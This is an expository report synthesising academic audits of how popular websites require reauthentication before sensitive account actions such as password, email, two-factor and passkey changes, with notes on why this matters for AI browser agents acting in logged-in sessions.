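# Which sensitive account actions popular websites protect with reauthentication

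## Sessions, reauthentication and what an audit records

Reauthentication requires a logged-in user to prove their identity again, with a password, code or other credential, before a website carries out a particular action. According to *Sudo mode*, a help page from the code-hosting service GitHub, signed-in users must authenticate again to delete their account or change its email address. Other sites allow these actions without reauthentication. This difference long mattered mainly for shared computers and hijacked accounts, but it now also matters for AI agents, programs that operate a browser on a user's behalf and so work in accounts that someone else has logged in to.

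No single study appears to test every action that could seriously harm an account holder, so an overall picture of which sites require reauthentication, and for which actions, has to combine studies that differ in date, sample and method. Two auditors can also test the same site in the same week and, in good faith, record opposite results, largely because they counted different things as a demand for proof of identity or checked at different times after login.

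### What a session hands over

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, does almost nothing to link one request to the next. Servers link them with cookies, small pieces of data that they give a browser to store and send back. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the draft meant to replace the current internet standard, describes cookies as the way a server maintains a continuous session. *Measuring Web Session Security at Scale*, by Calzavara, Jonker and colleagues, gives the example of a user called Alice, who submits her username and the password "fruit". The server checks them and returns a cookie containing the identifier 4ff2d165a. Her browser automatically attaches the cookie to its next page request, and the server greets her by name. She has sent her password only once, and until she logs out or the session expires, the site recognises her by the identifier alone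 unless it asks for further proof.

A session is the period in which a website treats a browser as logged in. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in July 2025, describes a session as being between the service and the software that the user runs. After login, the browser keeps the session going by holding a shared secret, usually a cookie, without further proof of who is using it.

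Having a logged-in session's cookies is often enough to get into an account, even from a suspicious machine. In *A Study of Multi-Factor and Risk-Based Authentication Availability*, Gavazzi, Williams and colleagues (2023) tested 46 popular sites that had blocked or challenged a suspicious login with the correct password. They logged in from the usual machine and copied the cookies to the suspicious one. This gave the second machine access on 36 sites, while the other ten refused it.

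An AI agent in the user's own browser can use the logged-in session without copying its cookie. When the agent clicks "change email address", the browser attaches the cookie as it would for the user's click, and the server receives a valid request from a logged-in account. Defences against cookie theft don't prevent this. Sites can hide the cookie from scripts running on the page, as NIST recommends. Newer "device-bound" sessions go further by making the browser prove that it holds a cryptographic key, so a copied cookie is useless elsewhere.

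The session does not give the agent the password, the phone that produces the codes, or the user's fingerprint. *Re-authentication (“sudo mode”)*, part of the developer documentation for the IT-management system GLPI, describes an attacker in the same position, who has found an unattended workstation or replayed a cookie and has only the session. Reauthentication stops this attacker by asking for proof that the session does not provide.

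### Seven actions, and what counts as a gate

In this report, a sensitive action is one that can transfer control of an account, spend money, disclose stored data in bulk or destroy the account. Seven such actions are worth comparing across sites, and two of them involve second factors or passkeys. A second factor is proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code from an app or a hardware key. A passkey is a cryptographic login credential, stored on one device or synced between several, that can replace the password.

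| Action | Harm it can do in the wrong hands |
|---|---|
| Changing the password | Locks the owner out and gives someone else a way back in after the session ends |
| Changing the email address | Sends future password-reset links to another person's inbox |
| Changing the second factor | Removes the check that would stop a stolen password, or makes the owner's own codes useless |
| Adding a passkey | Creates an extra way to log in that may outlast a change of password |
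| Adding a payment method | Gives the account money to spend, or puts a stolen card behind an innocent name |
| Deleting the account | Destroys stored files, messages and purchases, sometimes for good |
| Exporting data | Hands over years of messages, contacts or locations in one file |

Official advice covers most of this list. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, tells sites to require current credentials before changing a password or email address and before shipping a purchase to a new address. It also lists changing payment details and adding trusted devices as high-risk actions. Google Cloud's *Reauthenticating users*, a guide for developers using Google's login service, lists account deletion, email and password changes, and turning on a second factor. Neither lists data export, which is odd because an export may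 be the most complete disclosure a site can make.

An action is gated if the site will not carry it out without reauthentication. The usual gates are the current password, a second factor, a passkey, or a code sent to the email address already on file. Each requires something that the session by itself does not supply. (The emailed code is only as good as the separation between the account and the inbox. Anyone who has both open can pass it.)

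Confirmation dialogs and CAPTCHAs can also look like reauthentication in a screen recording, but neither checks who is using the account. An "are you sure?" dialog protects against accidental clicks, but anyone who can click the first button can also click the second or type DELETE into a box. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from bots, so a human thief could pass it. OWASP treats CAPTCHAs as a way to make automated login attempts slower and more expensive, and notes that attackers can send the puzzles to solving services. A CAPTCHA may still stop an AI agent, but it would stop one acting for the account's owner as readily as one acting for a thief.

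A notification is worth having because it may help the owner undo the damage, but it arrives after the change has gone through. *Configuration*, the settings page for django-allauth, a login package for sites built with the Django web framework, lists separate settings for making users reauthenticate before altering their account and for sending security emails. Both were off by default in August 2025.

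The easiest mistake is to count a code sent to the *new* email address as reauthentication. The code verifies only that someone reads the new inbox, and an intruder who has just entered his own address can do that.

Good audits record different security steps separately. In *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) ran a walkthrough audit, in which researchers opened accounts and recorded by hand each step a site required. Their form had 32 attributes, with separate entries for an identity check before the password form, a current-password field, CAPTCHAs and notifications. A single entry for "extra security steps" would have combined all four.

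### Why the clock matters

Each observation in an audit consists of a site, an action, the state of the account and the time since login. The last two are easy to leave out, but either can change whether the site requires reauthentication.

The timing of a test can change what an audit records, because a site may have a recent-login window, a period after login or reauthentication during which it does not ask again. Suppose a fictional bookshop, Larch Books, requires the password for an email change but has a ten-minute window. An auditor logs in at 2:00 and changes the address at 2:04. No password box appears, so she writes "no gate". If she had made the change at 2:45 in the same session, the box would have appeared and she would have written "current password". Both entries accurately describe what she saw, but the session may last for weeks, and "no gate" is true only during the ten-minute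 window.

The window can also distort the results for the rest of her visit. Suppose she comes back at 2:45 and enters the password to finish the email change, which starts a new ten-minute window. If she tries to delete the account at 2:48, she won't be prompted for the password, so she will record deletion as unprotected even though Larch Books normally requires reauthentication for it. To get accurate results, she would have to let the window expire before each action or start each one from an old session.

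Reauthentication windows vary considerably. Statamic's *Elevated Sessions* documentation gives a default of 15 minutes for the content-management system. GitHub allows two hours and restarts the clock with each sensitive action, so an auditor who tests several actions in quick succession may see only one prompt. In django-allauth, the check was "silently skipped" for 300 seconds after login until October 2026, when, according to the release notes (django-allauth, 2026), a recent login stopped counting and users had to reauthenticate explicitly. An auditor testing a site straight after login, with the check switched on, could therefore record "no gate" in September and "gate" in November even if the owner had only upgraded the package, so each observation also needs a date.

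A prompt that appears two minutes after login is good evidence that a site protects the action, but the absence of a prompt that early is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Krause and colleagues logged in, looked for the settings and then changed the password, so their tests came early in the session. This probably matters little for current-password fields, which are normally part of the form however long ago the user logged in. But the tests could have missed a separate identity check that appears before the form only when some time has passed since login.

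The state of an account includes whether it has a password, whether the user has turned on a second factor, how old the account is and who administers it. Until November 2026, django-allauth skipped its reauthentication checks for accounts that had no means of passing them, such as those opened through a social login and never given a password, but it now denies them access. At GitHub, most people whose accounts are managed by an enterprise get no prompt, because GitHub holds no credentials of theirs to check. An auditor who opens one new account per site sees only one of several possible states. Krause and colleagues left optional second factors off, which is sensible for comparing sites, but their results therefore describe accounts with the fewest credentials for a site to ask for.

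### Prompts that come and go

Some sites require proof of identity only when a login or action looks unusual. These risk-based prompts depend on factors such as the network address, browser, operating system and screen size, and may also depend on the account's history. Sites do not publish the formula they use to combine these factors.

Gavazzi and colleagues show how difficult it is to test the way sites respond to unusual logins. They first logged in to each site ten times from Boston, using Chrome on Ubuntu, to establish a normal pattern. They then logged in with the correct password from a Bulgarian address, using Firefox on Windows, and 37 sites blocked the attempt or demanded more proof. Two months later, when they tried from New Zealand using Safari on a Mac, 46 sites did so. Thirteen sites had changed their response, twelve of them towards more caution. The researchers could not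 tell whether this was because the accounts were older, the Bulgarian attempt had affected later checks, the sites treated New Zealand as more suspicious than Bulgaria, or the sites had changed their rules.

Krause and colleagues, who audited 111 sites between September 2024 and February 2025, met the same prompts "in a non-deterministic way" and list them among the limits on repeating their work. They also used fresh browser profiles, which have no history and so may well attract more suspicion than a laptop its owner has used for years. An audit can also miss prompts if a researcher uses her usual device and network, leading her to record an action as ungated when a stranger would have been prompted. This case is more relevant to an agent running in the user's own browser, because the agent shares the user's device and IP address and is unlikely to look unusual on those signals, at least.

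### What login studies leave out

The most widely circulated figures on this subject concern login. Gavazzi and colleagues found that 88 of 208 popular sites (42.31%) supported some form of multi-factor login. That figure is old, since they published it in August 2023 and drew most of the sites from a June 2021 popularity ranking. The closest recent figure covers only passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, crawled the 100,000 most popular sites on a March 2025 ranking and found passkey support at 20% of the top 100 and 6.9% of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. Much of that support is indirect, through buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

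Neither percentage measures what a site asks for after login. A site can require a hardware key at login and then let a logged-in user change the email address with no further check, while another may require only a password at login but ask for it again before every settings change. The crawler in the passkey study could not have distinguished these sites, because it never opened an account or submitted a login form. When Bhardwaj and Sastry checked the crawler against a directory of 163 sites known to support passkeys, it missed 20, eight of them because the option appears only after a user has an account.

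An audit can log in to a site and still not record which actions require reauthentication. Calzavara and colleagues logged in automatically to 6,124 sites and examined how they handle sessions. At 23% of the sites, cookies lacked protection that could keep an impostor from obtaining them, and 8% failed to end the session on the server when the user logged out. These results bear on how easily someone else could take over a session, but the study did not try to change an email address or delete anything.

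In a side experiment, Gavazzi and colleagues randomly picked 50 of the sites that had let their suspicious login through and examined the account settings. All 50 displayed personal data there, including home addresses and dates of birth. Forty-eight let the visitor edit it, and the other two required an emailed code first. Ten sites required email verification before a password change, even from the account's usual machine, so the suspicious login hadn't triggered the check. The other 40 allowed the change, and 19 of those sent a notice afterwards.

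Ten out of fifty is an imperfect measure of how many sites gate the change. The sample left out every site that had blocked the suspicious login, which probably removed some of the more careful ones. The audit also assumed that the intruder already knew the password, so a current-password field would not have stopped him, and some of the 40 sites that let the change through may well have had one.

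## Walkthrough audits of password changes and two-factor settings

Most password-change forms on popular websites include a field for the current password. Krause and colleagues found one on 80 of the 96 forms they examined between September 2024 and February 2025. Many of the 40 sites where Gavazzi and colleagues could change a password after a suspicious login therefore probably had one too. In an audit of two-factor settings from the summer of 2021, only slightly more than half of the sites checked the user's identity before a change. Both results depend heavily on which sites the researchers could get into and on what they counted as a form or a check.

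### Eighty forms out of 96

Krause and colleagues considered the top 402 sites in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites made for researchers. They opened free accounts on 111 of them and excluded the other 291. Some of the excluded sites required a paid subscription, a signed contract or a passport, some banned the new account, and others were not in English and did not work with Chrome's built-in translation. Two researchers independently went through each of the 111 sites, recorded their screens and settled disagreements by discussion.

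The researchers stopped after checking ten more sites without finding a new way of handling a password change. This rule is sensible for finding out what kinds of process exist, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how common each kind is, because the sites the researchers could access are not a random sample of popular sites, let alone of the web.

Sixteen of the 96 forms had no current-password field. Some of these sites may have checked the user earlier, since 11 of the 96 asked users to verify their identity again before showing the form. The published totals do not give the overlap between the two groups, so the number of sites with neither check could be anywhere from 5, if all 11 early checks were on sites without the field, to 16, if none were. These sites, 5% to 17% of the 96, changed the password for anyone holding the session. Krause and colleagues do not name sites with problematic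 processes.

Unusually, one site asked for the current password only after the researchers had confirmed the new one. By then, they had updated the entry in their password manager. They had trouble retrieving the old entry, could not finish the change, and had to reset the password to get back into the account.

The remaining 15 of the 111 sites had no change form to count. They sent users through the forgotten-password process, typically by emailing reset instructions. (Three sites offered no way to change a password from inside the account, and they must be among these 15 for the totals to add up.) A link emailed to the address already on file is a gate, just as an emailed code is. If these sites count as gated, between 95 and 106 of the 111 sites (86% to 95%) required some proof of identity for a password change.

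Krause and colleagues also give a figure of 80 out of 111 sites (72%), but this understates the share of protected sites because it leaves out the 15 that email a link.

The reset process also limits the protection a current-password field provides. Nearly every site in the study let users reset a forgotten password, and anyone who can read the account's inbox can do so without knowing the old one. On some sites, the emailed link opened a logged-in session and led straight to the ordinary change form. The form presumably didn't require the old password from these users, who might have forgotten it, even if it did require it from users who came through the settings menu.

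A site might include the current-password field only to stop users from reusing an old password, without having considered hijacked sessions. About half of the sites (48 of 96) blocked such reuse, and most of them did it by comparing the new password with the one typed into the current-password field. The field gives the same protection either way, but a developer who sees it mainly as a way to compare passwords has no particular reason to require it before account deletion.

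### What happens after the password changes

An intruder who changes the password can lock the owner out, and the owner's best hope is then to find out quickly. Of the 96 sites, 62 notified the owner of the change, usually by email, and the other 34 sent nothing. The totals do not show whether any of those 34 were also among the 5 to 16 sites with no check, the worst combination for the owner.

An account owner who suspects an intruder may change the password to lock them out, but the intruder stays logged in if the site leaves existing sessions open. Only eight of the 96 sites announced that a password change would end every session. Twelve announced that it would end some sessions, mostly sparing the one in use, and 21 logged the researchers out of their own session without warning. These groups cover at most 41 sites, so at least 55 gave no sign of ending any session.

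Some of those 55 sites may have ended the old sessions. The form recorded what a site announced and whether the researchers' own browser was logged out, but none of its 32 attributes involved a second device. Krause and colleagues nevertheless write that sessions were "terminated on only 8 of 96" sites, a stronger claim than their attribute supports. To settle this, a researcher would have to log in from two browsers, change the password in one and reload a page in the other.

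The first of their seven recommendations is to end other sessions, or at least to list them and offer to end them. The second is to always notify the user through a separate channel. None of the seven is about adding a current-password field, perhaps because so many sites already have one. They also point out that the value of ending sessions depends on how a site handles email address changes, since a warning is little use if it goes to an address the intruder has just entered.

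### Two-factor settings in the summer of 2021

The main evidence on second factors is older. In *A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys*, Ghorbani Lyastani, Backes and Bugiel (2022) wanted to know whether someone who had learned to use two-factor login on one site would find it familiar on the next. They began with 120 sites, choosing the most popular in each category from a public directory of services that support two-factor login. They dropped 35 because of language barriers, regional blocks or costs. Between June and August 2021, two researchers recorded themselves on the remaining 85 sites as they discovered the feature, read about it, set it up, logged in with it and turned it off.

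The researchers drew up 22 points of comparison from the recordings. Most concern ease of use, such as whether the site gives step-by-step instructions. Two concern whether the site verifies the user's identity again, one before a change to the two-factor settings and the other before a factor is turned off.

The first check matters because an intruder can turn on a second factor to lock the owner out, even though turning one on usually makes an account safer. Suppose an intruder has the session of a customer at the fictional Larch Books who has never used two-factor login. Without the check, he can enrol his own phone, and the next time the customer logs in, the shop will ask her for a code that only he receives. Two-factor login was optional on 79 of the 85 sites, so an intruder could probably have tried this on many accounts.

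During setup, more than four-fifths of sites required the user to confirm that the new factor worked, for instance by typing in the code currently showing in the authenticator app. Although this step resembles an identity check, the intruder at Larch Books could pass it by reading the code off his own phone. A code sent to a new email address has the same weakness. The audit rightly recorded this confirmation separately from identity verification.

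### Getting a count out of an entropy

Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues write in their text only that "most" sites verified identity before a settings change. But they also report a measure of inconsistency for each of the 14 points of comparison that applied to every site. This identity check is one of the 14, and its measure is precise enough to calculate how many sites required it.

The measure is Shannon entropy, which expresses how hard it is to guess what a site does without looking. If a share *p* of the sites verify identity and the rest do not, the entropy is

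H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 0 when all sites do the same thing and 1 when they split evenly. Take the six sites out of 85 that made two-factor login compulsory. Here *p* is about 0.071 and H comes to 0.368, which the researchers give as 0.37. The value is low because anyone who guessed "optional" every time would nearly always be right. (The example also confirms that they rounded their figures and did not simply cut them off after two decimals, which matters for the next step.)

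For verification before a settings change they report 0.99. The candidates are few:

| Sites that verify, out of 85 | Entropy | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.9951 | 1.00 |
| 47 | 0.9919 | 0.99 |
| 48 | 0.9879 | 0.99 |
| 49 | 0.9831 | 0.98 |

The formula gives the same result if the two answers are swapped, so 37 or 38 sites would also give 0.99. Since most sites verified the user, the number must be 47 or 48 of 85, or about 56%. The other 37 or 38 let anyone with the session change the settings. For notifications, the entropy was 1.00, and the researchers again write that most sites sent them, so the number is between 43 and 46.

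Entropy measures how inconsistent the sites are, not how secure they are, so it would have been 0 if none of the 85 sites had verified users.

About half of the sites verified the user's identity before turning off a second factor, and five did not let users turn it off at all. The researchers gave no entropy for this check, and "about half" is too imprecise to tell whether it was any rarer than the check before a settings change. It is surprising that it was not clearly more common, because the user already has a second factor enrolled, which gives the site another way to verify them.

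The researchers did not report which credentials each site required. They assumed that sites usually asked for the same ones as at login, the password and any second factor. Either would stop an attacker who has access only to a logged-in session, but only the second factor would stop one who also knows the password. If a site asks only for the password before turning off two-factor login, that second attacker can remove the one protection he could not otherwise get past.

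Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues covered setting up a factor and turning it off, but they did not test account recovery or what happens when a user replaces the phone number or email address that receives the codes. Moving the codes to another phone is arguably the most useful change an intruder could make, since two-factor login stays on and the settings page looks much the same.

### The thirty sites that almost never checked

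Whether a site verifies its users is probably not random, despite the entropy of 0.99. In the same study, Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues sorted the 85 sites into six clusters, grouping those that matched on the most points. The 30 sites in the largest cluster "almost entirely" omitted both verification and notification of settings changes.

If all 30 sites in the first cluster omitted verification, they make up most of the 37 or 38 sites that omitted it, leaving only seven or eight among the other 55. That number would be slightly higher if some sites in the cluster did verify. A second cluster, of just four sites, generally didn't verify either. Nearly all the sites outside these two clusters did, so the overall rate of 56% averages a high rate among those sites with a very low rate in the clusters.

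Some of this separation results from the clustering itself, because verification was one of the 14 points the researchers used to form the clusters. Their statistical test also favoured two, five or six clusters about equally, and they chose six because it gave the most useful description. But verification was only one of the 14 points, and clustering on all of them would not by itself produce a group of 30 that nearly all lacked it.

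The cluster includes well-known sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Booking.com, the code-hosting service GitLab and the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken. A site's membership does not prove that it skipped the check in 2021, since the cluster's description allows for exceptions, and it is no evidence of what the site does now.

Omitting both verification and notification is worse for the account's owner than omitting either one alone, because a check can stop an intruder and a notification at least tells the owner about the change. On the sites in this cluster, someone with access to the session could usually enrol his own phone without verifying his identity, and the owner would not find out until the next login.

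Less popular sites were more likely to be in the cluster. It included 6 of the 31 sites ranked in the top 500 (19%), 10 of the 29 ranked between 501 and 4,000 (34%), and 14 of the 25 ranked lower (56%). A test of the link between rank and cluster across all six clusters gave a p-value of 0.044, which is only just significant by the usual standard. The pattern is plausible, though, and if it holds, audits of only top-ranked sites give too favourable a picture of the web as a whole.

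### Comparing the two actions

| Action | Study | Sites | Proof required | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the password on a change form | Krause and colleagues, September 2024 to February 2025 | 96 | 80 to 91 | 5 to 16 |
| Changing the password, including sites that send users to a reset | Krause and colleagues, same dates | 111 | 95 to 106 | 5 to 16 |
| Changing two-factor settings | Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues, June to August 2021 | 85 | 47 or 48 | 37 or 38 |
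| Turning a second factor off | Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues, same dates | 85 | about half | the rest, except five that do not allow it |

On these figures, sites protect password changes far more consistently than two-factor settings. Part of the gap comes from the samples, because every site in the password study ranked in the top 402, while the two-factor study included much lower-ranked sites, where checks were probably rarer. A rough correction is to treat every site in the two clusters that generally skipped verification as skipping it, and every other site as requiring it. On that assumption, 23 of the 31 sites in the top 500, or 74%, verified identity before a settings change. This is slightly too high, because the same assumption gives 51 sites overall rather than the 47 or 48 implied by the entropy, but it is still below the 86% to 95% for password changes.

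More than three years separate the two sets of observations, and some sites may have added checks in between. Individual sites cannot be compared to find out, because Krause and colleagues published no results by site. The two lists also share only 23 domains, including Google, Amazon, PayPal and GitHub, and only one of these, the certificate company DigiCert, was in the cluster of 30.

I would expect some of the gap to be real all the same.

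Password change forms usually ask for the old password, and sites that don't are departing from convention. Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues note that most sites added two-factor login after their original design. Whoever added the settings page therefore had to decide anew whether to require reauthentication to change those settings.

### What the auditors could not see

The accounts in the password study had no optional second factor, so the audit did not test which sites also require a code from users who have enrolled an authenticator app. Some of the 80 sites with a current-password field may require one, as may some of the 5 to 16 with no check. The two-factor study is less affected by this limitation because its researchers had already enrolled a factor when they tried to turn it off.

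Both teams could have missed checks that sites skip when the user has logged in recently. In the password study, extra verification at login may have had a similar effect. Of the 96 sites, 19 emailed the researchers a code at login because the attempt looked unusual, and two sent one by text message. A site that had just confirmed the user's identity this way might well not ask again a few minutes later, so the count of 11 sites with an early check is probably an undercount.

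Many people use their accounts long after logging in. Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues also surveyed 308 users of two-factor login, and a few described ways of avoiding it, such as never logging out. One wrote of trying to stay logged in to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase "so I don't have to go through it again". A check before a settings change matters most when a session has been open for weeks, but neither audit tested such a session.

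Most sites surely check the current password, but the password study did not test this. It recorded only whether the form had a current-password box. A researcher who types the right password sees the change go through even if the server ignores the box. Detecting this would require typing a wrong password, and none of the study's 32 attributes covers that.

The missing sites probably matter more than any of this. Seven sites in the password study are labelled "finance", but none is a high-street bank. Three are news publishers (Bloomberg, CNBC and the *Financial Times*), and the others are Intuit, PayPal, Stripe and Binance. Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues dropped nearly all banking and government sites because they could not open accounts there. They mention that European payment rules may dictate how some sites authenticate customers, so banks may well be stricter than the sites in either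 sample, but neither study can confirm this. Paid services are also largely absent, and the password study does not include Facebook or Instagram.

Larger samples are rare because the work is slow. According to *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023), the largest earlier study to examine sites' password policies by hand covered 150 sites, and such studies lean towards highly ranked sites. Researchers can survey more widely by reading help pages instead. Markert, Adhikari and Das (2023), in *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites*, looked at 158 sites popular in 30 countries and recorded whether each one advised users on matters such as recovering a hacked account. They found between 37% and 77% of the advice they looked for, depending on the stage of recovery and the region, with the largest gaps on sites popular in Africa and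 Oceania. These percentages don't measure how many sites require reauthentication, since a site can give excellent advice about passwords and still change one without asking for the old one. They do suggest that the results of two audits made up mostly of American and European sites may not apply elsewhere.

The two-factor data is the older of the two sets. Krause and colleagues opened their last account in February 2025 and published the final version of their paper in August 2026. Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues made their two-factor recordings in the summer of 2021, before passkeys were in wide use, and already noted that Google was planning to make two-factor login compulsory for more of its users. Their results for 47 or 48 sites are best read as a record of that summer. The concentration of missing checks in one group of sites is more likely to have lasted, because a site with neither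 verification nor notification in 2021 had to add both, and nothing in the account would have prompted its users to ask for them.

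## Tests from an intruder's position: email changes and new passkeys

In both walkthrough audits, the researchers had every credential a site might request. Other teams open test accounts but act as an intruder who has only a logged-in session or a few minutes with the owner's device, and they record what the site still lets them do. Unlike a walkthrough, this can show whether the server actually checks the password. If a tester changed the email address without supplying any password, the site had no working password check for that account at that moment.

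A blocked attempt proves less than a successful one because it shows only that the site blocked one way of making the change. In some of the tests below, another way was open.

The results also depend on what access the test assumes the intruder has. A password prompt stops someone who has only copied a session cookie, but not a former partner who knows the password. An emailed code stops both if neither can open the owner's inbox. An AI agent in a logged-in browser starts with much the same access as someone with the cookie, so tests that withhold the password match its position more closely.

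### One Facebook session, 95 services

The largest test of this kind examined accounts that people access through a "Log in with Facebook" button, a form of single sign-on. When a user presses the button, the site sends the browser to Facebook. If the browser already has a Facebook session, Facebook can confirm who the user is without showing a login form, and the site then starts its own session. The standard behind such buttons lets a site require Facebook to check the user's password again.

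Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018), in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, tested 29 websites from the 500 most popular and 66 iPhone apps. They opened an account on each through Facebook, used it as a customer would, and logged out. Then they tried to get back in using just the Facebook session. Only two of the 95 services consistently required the Facebook password. A third, a dating app, displayed a password prompt, but the researchers bypassed it.

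On most of the other services, the tester could do whatever the owner could. At Uber that included following a trip in real time and, in one experiment, tipping the driver. Expedia's account pages showed a passport number, and the clothing shop Shein's showed body measurements. The researchers counted 7,287 sites among the top 100,000 that accepted a Facebook login. In principle, someone with access to the owner's Facebook session could get into any of those sites where the owner had an account linked to Facebook.

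Stealing such a session was also easier at the time. Network staff at the researchers' university counted 5,729 exposed Facebook session cookies on the campus wireless network between January and May 2017. A year earlier, as Ghasemisharif and colleagues recount, Sivakorn and colleagues had shown that cookies sent over unencrypted connections gave access to private data and account functions at major services. Facebook fixed its leak when the researchers reported it, but the copied-cookie tests by Gavazzi and colleagues showed that cookies are still useful to intruders.

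### Fifteen email changes without a password

On the 29 websites, the researchers also tried to replace the email address on the account.

| Result | Websites |
|---|---|
| The change did not require the password | 15 |
| The change required the password | 7 |
| The site did not allow the change | 5 |
| The site did not use passwords | 2 |

Of the 15 sites in the top row, nine would then send a password-reset link to the new address, and the other six let the tester set a password directly. Four services (Booking.com, Onedio, Taringa and Teepr Deals) neither required authentication for these changes nor notified the owner.

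Ghasemisharif and colleagues report that an intruder could keep long-term access on 22 of the 29 sites, even after losing the Facebook session. They do not break down the 22, but 15 sites allowed an email change without a password and seven allowed one with a password, which also makes 22. The intruder could therefore apparently keep access on every site that allowed email changes, including those that required a password.

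Their findings at *The Guardian* suggest how a reauthentication check could fail in this way. The newspaper's site required the Facebook password before it would open the account settings. But it also let anyone in the session create a separate *Guardian* password without proving their identity, and the new password then gave full access, so requiring a password protected very little.

The seven sites may not all have failed for this reason. The researchers also found five websites, including Pinterest and Quora, where a tester could link a second Facebook account to the owner's account and log in with it from then on. The owner's login kept working, and nothing on the site looked different. On Pinterest, the owner could not regain sole control.

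### What the missing passwords do to the figure

In the tests, an intruder could change the email address without the password on 15 of 29 sites, but this figure is misleading as a description of the sites because the researchers had opened every account through Facebook. A password was optional on 25 of the 29 sites and compulsory on two. According to the published method, the testers added whatever information a site required, which suggests that they did not set optional passwords.

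If so, at most two of the 15 test accounts had a password. On the other 13 or more, the site had no password to ask for, and some of these sites may well have shown a password box to a customer who had one. The researchers' notes on the file-storage site Mediafire describe something close to this: the email address came from Facebook and remained modifiable until the user set a password. (They also write that six of the 15 sites let a tester set a password "without entering the old password", which leaves it unclear whether there was an old one.)

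The missing passwords do not excuse the sites entirely.

Seven sites required a password to change the email address. Only two sites made a password compulsory at signup, so at least five of the seven demanded one even though a user could have signed up without it. These sites presumably made such users create a password first or, like *The Guardian*, sent them back to Facebook for a check. The 15 sites that did not protect the change could have done the same, or emailed a code to the old address.

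The figure is a fair count of the sites that did not require reauthentication for an email change by users who had signed up through Facebook and never set a password. The study doesn't support any figure for users with passwords. The number could be anywhere from none of the 15 sites to all of them, though a high number would be surprising given how many sites ask for the old password before a password change.

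The group without passwords is not small. In September 2017, the researchers' crawler found single sign-on at 6.3% of the sites it could process from the top million, and at 10.8% of the top 100,000.

### Kayak's partial gate

In the travel company Kayak's iPhone app, a tester with only the owner's Facebook session could read bookings and trips, but needed the Facebook password to see payment information, change email settings or add a traveller. The researchers tested Kayak only as an app, so it is not one of the 29 websites.

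This shows that a service can gate an action even if its users have no password with it, by relying on the password they use elsewhere. Kayak chose to interrupt users only at settings through which someone could spend money or take over the account. It left ungated the part that discloses where the owner will be and on which dates, which a stalker or burglar might value more than a card number.

The researchers tried every remedy they could identify for the owner of the Kayak account, including changing both passwords, logging out and withdrawing the app's permission at Facebook, but the intruder kept partial read access.

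### Newer evidence on email changes

No later study appears to have repeated the email test on a comparable set of sites. The closest is *Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025), an audit of account recovery presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Rao and Sonkeri tested 22 sites from the top 200 of the Tranco ranking, leaving out the 13 most popular. Among other things, they checked whether each site required further authentication before a user added or removed a second factor, and whether it did the same for a recovery method (the email address or phone number to which the site sends a reset code).

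Rao and Sonkeri found that sites required reauthentication for changes to second factors but not for changes to recovery methods. Their slides present this as a general pattern and give no count of sites, so some sites may differ on either point. They also report that sites did not send alerts for every change to security settings, so some owners would not be told about a new recovery address.

The finding is still useful because the sample avoids the main weakness of the 2018 test. Every site had to support second factors and offer its own login credential, so each had something to ask users for in a check. In the summer of 2021, Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues found a check on two-factor settings at slightly more than half of sites. If the pattern holds beyond the 22, protection of those settings has improved since then, while protection of the email address that receives reset codes has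 lagged.

*The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, cites studies in which 80% to 89% of sites reset a forgotten password by email, so on most sites an intruder who changes the account's email address can then reset the password. Wang, Arora and Reiter also examined 50 major websites between August and October 2024 to work out which combinations of credentials open an account. They deliberately left out users who are already logged in, so their tests don't show whether sites require reauthentication before an email change.

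*Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) took up another idea from the 2018 paper, that an intruder might open an account in someone's name before that person signs up. According to Microsoft's summary (2022), the intruder may keep access after the rightful owner resets the password, either through a session the site never ended or an extra email address or phone number the intruder added earlier. This is a reason to require reauthentication for adding an email address as well as for replacing one, though it doesn't show how many sites do.

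As of 2026, the available count of popular sites that require reauthentication for an email change is eight years old and comes from unusual accounts. More recent evidence shows a pattern but gives no count. Both suggest that sites protect email changes less strongly than password changes, but neither gives a reliable percentage for the web as a whole.

### Adding a passkey

A new passkey can be harder to notice than a new email address. An account can usually hold several passkeys, so an intruder can add his own while the owner's passkeys and password keep working.

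*A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and names the services examined. It focuses on intruders who know their victims, such as a violent partner, a relative or a co-worker. These intruders can often get hold of the victim's unlocked phone or already know a password. The researchers examined six services between February and April 2024 and chose another 15 from the top 200 sites that July. Two services were on both lists, so the total was 19.

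Thirteen of the 19 yield a clear observation of what the service asked for when someone already logged in added another passkey:

| Service | Required before adding a passkey | Emailed the owner about the new passkey | Owner could list passkeys | Owner could remove one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Password and emailed code | No, only the code | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
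| Amazon | Emailed code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PayPal | A further check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung | A further check | No | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intuit | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roblox | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe | Nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| eBay | Nothing | No | No | Only by changing the password |
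| CVS | Nothing | No | No | No |

Eight of the 13 sites required no reauthentication to add a passkey. Adobe, eBay and the pharmacy chain CVS also sent no email about the new passkey, and at CVS the account owner could not see or remove passkeys.

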